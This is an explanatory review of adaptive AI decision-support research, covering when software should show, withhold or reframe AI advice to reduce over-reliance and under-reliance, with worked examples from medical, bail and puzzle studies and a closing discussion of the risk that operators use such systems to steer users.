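A person's need for help can change from one case to the next, so a single match between a user and a design may not last. A doctor may be good at reading one kind of scan and poor at another, and she may trust a tool less after it has misled her twice in a morning. Adaptive support is help whose type, amount or timing the software changes for each user or decision. A fully adaptive system repeats four steps:

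1. It estimates the user's state, such as her skill on this kind of case or her trust in the tool.
2. It chooses a kind of help.
3. It records her decision and, where possible, whether the decision was right.
4. It updates its estimates before the next case.

Several of the systems below leave out part of this loop. Some learn everything in advance from other people's decisions, and some adapt their help more to the case than to the user.

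### Showing or withholding advice

The simplest choice is whether to show the AI's advice at all. Suppose half of a doctor's scans come from an old machine she has used for years, and half from a new machine that produced most of the AI's training images.

| | AI right | Doctor right alone |
|---|---|---|
| Old machine | 60% | 75% |
| New machine | 95% | 65% |

Suppose also that she follows 80% of the advice she sees, whether or not it is right, and otherwise gives her own answer. With advice on every scan, she is right on 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 75 = 63% of the old machine's scans and 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 65 = 89% of the new machine's, or 76% overall. If the software hides its advice on the old machine's scans, she is right on 75% of those and 89% of the new machine's, or 82% overall. The table adds an equally skilled colleague who follows only 40% of the advice.

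| | No advice | Advice on every scan | Advice on the new machine's scans only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 80% | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Follows 40% | 70% | 73% | 76% |

Both doctors improve without getting better at recognising wrong advice, which people in most of the experiments so far found hard. The doctor who follows more advice gains more because she was making more mistakes than her colleague by following bad advice. His main problem is that he ignores good advice. If he followed all the advice on the new machine's scans, he would be right 85% of the time.

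The same rule suits both doctors, so the software doesn't have to identify which one is using it. It would have to if their skills differed. For example, a newly hired doctor who is right on only 50% of the old machine's scans without advice, and who follows 80% of the AI's advice, would be right on 58% with it. Hiding the AI's weak advice on these scans would lower her accuracy, because the AI is still right more often than she is.

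### Estimating who is likelier to be right

In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate both sides of that comparison for every case. Participants used five facts about a person, including age, occupation and years of education, to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant first judged 20 people without help. The software turned these answers into if-then rules that imitated the participant's judgments, and the participant could then correct the rules.

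For each new case, the software found the ten most similar people in its records, whose incomes it already had, and checked how often the participant's rules would have judged them correctly. Less similar people counted for less:

estimated chance of being right = average of [*w* × (1 if the rules are right, 0 if wrong) + (1 − *w*) × 0.5], where *w* = 2 ÷ (2 + distance)

If all ten people are at a distance of 1, each has a weight of two-thirds. If the rules get eight of them right, the estimate is ⅔ × 0.8 + ⅓ × 0.5 = 70%. If the AI's confidence in its own answer is 60%, the software treats the participant as the better judge of this case.

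In a trial with 30 people, the method correctly identified whether the person or the AI was right in 76.4% of cases where only one of them was, compared with 66.7% for a rule that used the AI's confidence alone. The researchers then tested three ways of using the estimates in an experiment with 293 people and an AI that was right 70% of the time.

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
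| The AI's answer and its confidence | 72.0% |
| The AI's answer and both estimates | 75.8% |
| The AI's answer, but only after their own if they were the likelier to be right | 76.7% |
| An explanation, with the AI's answer only if the AI was the likelier to be right | 75.4% |

The best design raised accuracy by almost 5 percentage points over showing the AI's confidence, or about one more correct answer in 20. It was the only design with a clearly statistically significant advantage over that display. The improvement came mainly from people agreeing with the AI less often when it was wrong.

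When the software rated the participant as the better judge but the AI was right, people who couldn't see the AI's answer did worse than people in the other two adaptive groups. Having people answer first still let them use the AI's answer as a second opinion, which may be why this design did slightly better overall. Requiring people to answer first in every case has had mixed results, but here they had to do so only when they were likely to be right.

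Of the 59 participants who saw both estimates, 14 doubted that software could measure their ability and 15 ignored the estimates. Five became less confident when the estimate of their own ability was low, which helps only if that estimate is accurate.

### Learning when advice helps

A system can also use the results of earlier decisions to learn when to give advice, without modelling how each person thinks. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) trained a model on 6,250 predictions by 250 people about whether defendants would break the terms of their release. They trained it to identify when an algorithm's estimate would be closer to the outcome than the person's.

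The researchers then asked 1,096 crowd workers to estimate the risk for 50 defendants each. Everyone gave a first estimate alone. One group then saw the algorithm's estimate only when the model predicted that it would be more accurate than theirs, and could change their answer. Other groups saw it always, never, at random, or only when it was in fact more accurate, which the researchers could determine because they had the real outcomes.

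The error for each defendant is the gap between the estimated probability and the outcome, which is 0 or 1. One score subtracts the error from 1, and the other subtracts the squared error, which penalises large errors more heavily.

| Advice shown | Right choice to show or hide it | 1 − error | 1 − squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% | 0.560 | 0.719 |
| Always | 42.0% | 0.578 | 0.770 |
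| At random | 58.4% | 0.578 | 0.755 |
| When the model predicted a benefit | 74.1% | 0.622 | 0.781 |
| With perfect timing | 100% | 0.653 | 0.825 |

The algorithm alone scored about 0.60 and 0.80 on the two measures, so people with well-timed advice beat it on one and did slightly worse on the other. Random timing was no better than constant advice, which suggests that giving less advice isn't enough by itself.

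The averages improved, but people made fewer mistakes of one kind and more of another. Noti and Chen counted an estimate above 30% as high risk. With the learned timing, people wrongly rated 22.9% of the defendants who did not break the terms as high risk, compared with 38.0% when they always saw the advice. But they missed 51.4% of the defendants who broke the terms, compared with 41.8%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how a court weighs needless detention against mistaken release.

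Constant advice also changed how people made their first estimates. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero. People without advice predicted zero 10.5% of the time, and those predictions were more accurate than their others. People who always saw the advice almost never predicted zero, while those shown advice at the learned times did so in 11.0% of their predictions. Showing advice less often may help people keep skills that the software lacks, although 50 predictions in one session are weak evidence about years of work.

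Noti and Chen's model used only the case and the user's first estimate, so it treated all users alike. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) describes a method that also uses a person's past decisions to predict whether they will accept advice. The method shows a recommendation only if one of its rules covers the case and the predicted chance of acceptance is at least 50%. This avoids giving advice that the person is likely to reject, but someone who readily accepts advice will also readily accept the software's mistakes.

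### Choosing support by trial and feedback

*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that starts with no information about the user and learns during the task. It treats the choice of support as a contextual bandit, a type of problem named after slot machines. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide her plays between trying each machine and using the one that has paid best. Here the machines are the kinds of support, and a correct decision is the payout. The "context" is the case, which matters because the best support may differ from case to case.

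The more successful of the two versions looks up the user's past decisions on the most similar cases and averages her errors under each kind of support. It usually picks the support with the lowest average, but sometimes tries one it has seldom used. After each decision, the user learns whether she was right, and the software adds the result to its records.

Thirty people each identified animals in 100 images, either alone, with a model's prediction or with other people's labels. The researchers had corrupted some images so that the model was unreliable on some animals and the other people's labels were unreliable on different ones. By the last ten images, people helped by the more successful version of the system that adapted support to each user made significantly fewer mistakes than people who always had the same support. They also did better than people whose support followed the same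 rule for everyone, derived from ten earlier participants.

Each group had only five people, and the researchers designed the task so that switching between kinds of support would help. Most of the benefit may also have come from adapting to the animal in the image rather than to the user, since the same corrupted images would have misled anyone.

The second task, with 50 people, is a better test of personalization because nobody built the differences into it. Participants answered 60 questions on biology, computer science, US foreign policy and elementary mathematics, with or without answers from an early OpenAI language model. Personalized support was no more accurate on average than always showing the model's answers. Most participants did better with the model throughout, and a system like this can't gain much when one kind of help suits nearly everyone. The software did learn to hide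 the model's answers from some people who were good at mathematics, the one subject in which the model was weak.

### Learning a policy from past users

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) wanted software that could also help people learn. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, they used reinforcement learning, which finds the actions that lead to the most reward over a series of steps. "Offline" means the software learns from a fixed set of past data, so it doesn't experiment on the people who later use it.

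Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as Daniel, a 31-year-old cook who wanted to lose weight and become more flexible. Pilates and tai chi would suit him better than running and rope skipping, which do little for flexibility.

The software describes each moment as a state with five parts:

- whether the user's need for cognition is low or high;
- which of four concepts decides the question: exercise intensity, the person's goal, safety or a medical condition;
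- whether the AI's recommendation is right;
- whether the user has answered at least about 60% of the earlier questions on that concept correctly;
- whether she did well or badly on three questions at the start.

There are 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 possible states. In each state, the software can offer no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that reveals both.

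The reward combines two results:

*r* = (1 − λ)*p* + λ*d*

Here *p* is 1 if the user answers the current question correctly and 0 otherwise, and *d* is 1 if she later answers a test question on the same concept correctly without help. The designer sets λ between 0, which rewards only immediate accuracy, and 1, which rewards only learning.

The software keeps a table with a value *Q* for every combination of state *s* and help *a*. It goes through the past decisions one at a time and adjusts the value for each:

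*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

The bracket is the difference between the outcome and the table's prediction, where the outcome is the reward plus γ times the highest value in the next state, *s*′. γ sets how much future rewards count, and the learning rate α sets how much of the difference is added to the table's value. Suppose the table gives an explanation a value of 0.60 in some state, α is 0.1 and γ is 0. A correct answer raises the value to 0.60 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.64, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.54. After many passes through the data, the software picks the help with the highest value in each state.

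The data came from 142 people, who each answered 24 questions with randomly assigned kinds of help and 9 test questions without help. That makes 3,408 assisted decisions for 64 × 4 = 256 combinations, about 13 each. For immediate accuracy, the researchers set λ and γ to 0, and for learning, they set λ to 1 and γ to 0.99.

With the table for immediate accuracy, the software usually showed help when the AI was right and withheld it when the AI was wrong. For people with a low need for cognition, the software sometimes offered the button instead of withholding help. In the training data, these people had pressed the button only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, so offering them the button was nearly the same as giving no help.

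Buçinca and colleagues then tested the policies on new people.

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 316 | 964 |
| Compared with | A recommendation and explanation every time | The same, an explanation every time, or random help |
| Immediate accuracy | Better with the accuracy policy, in both need-for-cognition groups | Better with the accuracy policy, in both groups |
| Learning | No better with the learning policy than with constant recommendations | No significant differences between policies |

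In the first test, people with a high need for cognition scored 59% alone and 75% with the accuracy policy, compared with 71% for the AI. In the second, people with a low need for cognition scored 77% with the accuracy policy, compared with 73% for the AI. The policy designed for learning showed signs of success only in the first test, where people with a low need for cognition learned more from it than from the accuracy policy. The second, larger test did not replicate that result, possibly because it had fewer practice questions to learn from.

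The accuracy results have a serious weakness, because the state included whether the AI was right. The researchers acknowledge that this is unrealistic and say they did it to simplify the experiment. Software with this information could correct its own answer. The experiments therefore show what near-perfect timing can do, but a real system would have to estimate whether the AI was right.

Even with that advantage, people missed much of the possible gain. If those who scored 59% alone had accepted every correct recommendation and done as well as usual on the other questions, they would have scored about 88%. They may have rejected some good advice, and the policy also sometimes gave them an explanation without the recommendation.

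The experiments are also weak evidence for tailoring help to personality. The policies for people with low and high need for cognition did not differ significantly when the goal was immediate accuracy. They did differ when the goal was learning, but the system mostly failed to achieve that goal. Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, presents adaptive support as a potential solution to a cycle in which over-reliance erodes expertise. The results are much stronger evidence that adaptive support improves decisions than that it protects expertise.

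One result suggests that over-reliance doesn't always come from a lack of thought. In the second test, people with a low need for cognition learned more when they always had explanations without recommendations than when they had both, but they also over-relied more. The explanations were true even when they supported the wrong exercises, so someone could learn from the explanation that running is intense and still choose it for Daniel, who needed to become more flexible.

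### Adapting to trust

Unlike a personality trait, a user's trust can change within minutes. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested AI assistance that adapts to the user's current trust. Lay people answered school science questions, while doctors, who were recruited online, diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms. In each of 30 cases, participants gave an initial answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

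These ratings predicted how people responded to the next piece of advice. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that conflicted with their own, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason therefore gave people different help depending on their last rating. If the rating was below 5, people also saw a supporting explanation, a few sentences by GPT-4o in favour of the AI's answer. If it was above 8, they saw a counter-explanation with one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. The researchers measured the effect using "total inappropriate reliance", the sum of the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance.

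| | Supporting explanation when trust was low | Counter-explanation when trust was high |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted error | Under-reliance fell 13–31% | Over-reliance fell 10–23% |
| Total inappropriate reliance | Fell 9–38% | Fell 19–36% |
| Accuracy of final answers | Rose 10–19% | Rose 8–20% |

The ranges cover three experiments: science questions with a well-calibrated AI, science questions with an overconfident one, and the diagnoses. The supporting explanations helped most with the overconfident AI. All the figures include only cases where the person and the AI disagreed and trust was low or high, so the improvement across all of a user's decisions was smaller.

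Showing the same explanations every time worked less well. Always showing supporting explanations even made the doctors' decisions less accurate, perhaps because they saw many persuasive arguments for wrong answers and had no particular reason to doubt them. In another experiment with the science questions, making people with high trust wait 10 seconds before their final answer reduced over-reliance, perhaps because it gave them time to reconsider. When trust was low, a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help, perhaps because a pause gave people no new reason to believe the answer.

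The approach also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the science questions. When trust was low or high, accuracy in disagreements rose from 58.4% to 67.8%. The researchers couldn't recruit enough doctors to repeat this test.

The experiments with doctors had only 20 people in each group. The percentages in the table also need caution because the explanations can change people's trust, so the moments of low or high trust may have come from different people and cases in each group. Srinivasan and Thomason reduced this problem by also comparing all the disagreements, whatever the level of trust. The benefits were smaller in this analysis but appeared in almost every comparison.

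The system also requires users to rate their trust after every case, which few doctors would tolerate for long. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the AI's recent accuracy and similar clues. Their best estimate had a correlation of 0.51 with new users' actual ratings. None of the methods scored above 0.5 at detecting low or high trust, on a scale where 1 means finding every such moment without a false alarm, so the system still needs the ratings for now.

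### Adapting to over-reliance

Swaroop and colleagues (2024) found that over-reliance was fairly stable within a session but that personality predicted it poorly. Software can instead test how a user responds to wrong advice. The follow-up study, *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025), added probe questions, on which the AI is set up to recommend a wrong answer. Participants solved the same kind of logic puzzles with a 20-minute time limit.

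The researchers expected easy puzzles to make the best probes, because most people accept some wrong advice on hard puzzles, but only someone who isn't checking would accept it on an easy one. They also expected probes to work better if the advice appeared before the user answered. With well-chosen probes, two questions were enough to predict with more than 90% accuracy whether a participant would be in the more over-reliant half of the group. Predictions from ten minutes of ordinary observation had been much less accurate in the 2024 data.

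In a second study, the software personalized its help after the two probes. It could show the AI's answer immediately, after the user's own answer or not at all, depending on the puzzle's difficulty and the AI's uncertainty. For example, it hid uncertain advice from people who over-relied but could show it to others, who were likely to check it. People who over-relied became more accurate than under the comparison policies, while the others did about equally well under every policy.

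This supports the tentative 2024 finding that only some users need extra protection. It also suggests that an organisation could give everyone that protection without losing accuracy, so the main reason to personalise may be to save careful users' time. The new study found a clearer link between over-reliance and a low need for cognition than the earlier one, but the probes measure over-reliance directly.

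Probes are harder to use at work. Nobody should give a doctor deliberately wrong advice about a current patient, so a hospital could use probes only on past cases. Doctors who discovered the probes might also become suspicious of sound advice.

### How accurate the software's estimates must be

All of these systems can fail if their estimates are poor. In the example with two scanners, suppose the software can't see which machine took a scan and has to guess. If it guesses correctly for a share *q* of the scans from each machine, the doctor who follows 80% of the advice is right on

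64 + 18*q*

per cent of the scans. She scores 82% if every guess is correct, but constant advice already gives her 76%, so the guesses have to be right more than two-thirds of the time. The threshold is the same for her colleague who follows 40%. It is well above one-half because hiding good advice about the new machine's scans costs twice as much as showing weak advice about the old machine's.

Noti and Chen's model made the right choice 74% of the time on its own task. At that rate, the doctor in the example would score about 77%, only one percentage point more than with constant advice.

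The AI's confidence is the obvious basis for such guesses, but only if it is well calibrated, and calibration can get worse when a hospital buys a new scanner or treats different patients. Errors the AI makes with high confidence are the most harmful, because the software will show that advice. Hiding less confident advice may make this worse if users conclude that whatever the software does show must be reliable.

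### New users and slow feedback

Software has little data about a new user. Ma and colleagues needed 20 unaided decisions from each person and a session for correcting the rules, while Bhatt and colleagues used 60 to 100 decisions. Twenty decisions are too few to measure skill precisely. If a doctor is right 75% of the time, her score on 20 cases will usually fall between about 55% and 95%, so the software could rank her below an AI that is right 60% of the time.

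Learning from past users, as Buçinca and colleagues did, means that a new user has to answer only a short questionnaire and a few questions. But the software then assumes that the new user resembles earlier users who gave the same answers. A sensible compromise would start with the design that works best on average and depart from it only as evidence about the individual builds up.

Bhatt's system and the trust experiments also gave users the correct answer immediately. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a shadow was cancer, and may never learn about patients who went elsewhere. The answers that do arrive can also be unrepresentative. If a hospital takes biopsies only from patients whose scans looked suspicious, the software will receive data on the doctor's false alarms much sooner than on the cancers she missed.

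Users also change while the software is learning about them. Srinivasan and Thomason object that Bhatt's approach assumes people will keep responding to each kind of support in the same way, when a few bad recommendations can change how they respond to the next one. Swaroop and colleagues found signs of such changes in 2025. People who had seen only immediate advice later used the AI differently from people who had seen a mixture. An estimate from a user's first week may therefore reflect habits that the software created.

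### What missing advice tells the user

When software sometimes withholds advice, users may read meaning into its absence. If the doctor in the example knows the rule, she can infer from missing advice that she is probably better than the AI on this scan. If she doesn't, she may conclude that the AI found nothing wrong. The skilled mammography readers who missed cancers may have made a similar mistake when their software left an area unmarked. A screen should therefore distinguish "no tumour found" from "no advice given".

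Showing advice selectively can also hint to people that their first estimate was wrong. In Noti and Chen's experiment, the learned policy showed the algorithm's estimate only when it was probably better than the person's. People moved 81% of the way towards the estimate when they saw it, compared with 32% when they saw advice every time.

However, people moved 77% of the way toward the advice even when it appeared at random. In this group, those who received advice less often followed it more closely. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect and suspect that people get used to constant advice and discount it. The difference between random and constant advice may have other causes, since the experiment didn't isolate the effect of frequency.

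Giving advice less often could help the colleague in the scanner example. If it led him to follow 80% of the advice instead of 40%, his score would rise from 76% to 82%. But it could also make an occasional confident error more persuasive. People may respond differently to selective advice than to constant advice, so designers have to test the two separately.

Withholding advice also raises a question of responsibility. Suppose a hospital's software detected a possible cancer but hid the warning because it rated the radiologist as the better judge, and she missed the cancer. The patient could reasonably ask why the radiologist wasn't shown the warning. Changing when the advice appears, as in the most accurate of Ma's designs, avoids this problem because the radiologist still sees the advice before she makes her final decision.

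### When adapting becomes steering

Software that can predict how someone will respond to advice can also push that person towards a decision. An insurer could show doctors counter-explanations only when the AI recommends an expensive treatment, and supporting explanations only when it recommends a cheap one. Each explanation might be accurate, but together they would favour the insurer. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, investors changed their rankings more often when the AI tailored its arguments to them, but their ratings of the AI did not reflect this. Satisfaction surveys would therefore be a poor way to detect such steering.

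In Buçinca's system the designer chooses the reward, and the same update would work if the system were rewarded whenever a user accepted a recommendation, rather than for accuracy or learning. Buçinca and colleagues argue that users should set the goals instead of managers. They also warn that employers could misuse records of a worker's skill or willingness to think, and they would let workers decide which of these traits the software may track. Srinivasan and Thomason want systems to notify users that their trust is being modelled.

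Disclosure alone would not show the doctor which way the software was pushing her, because she sees only her own cases and the help she received. An organisation could check by giving a random share of cases a fixed kind of help and comparing the final decisions with those made under adaptive help. The comparison would show whether the adaptive system led to more cheap treatments without better results for patients.
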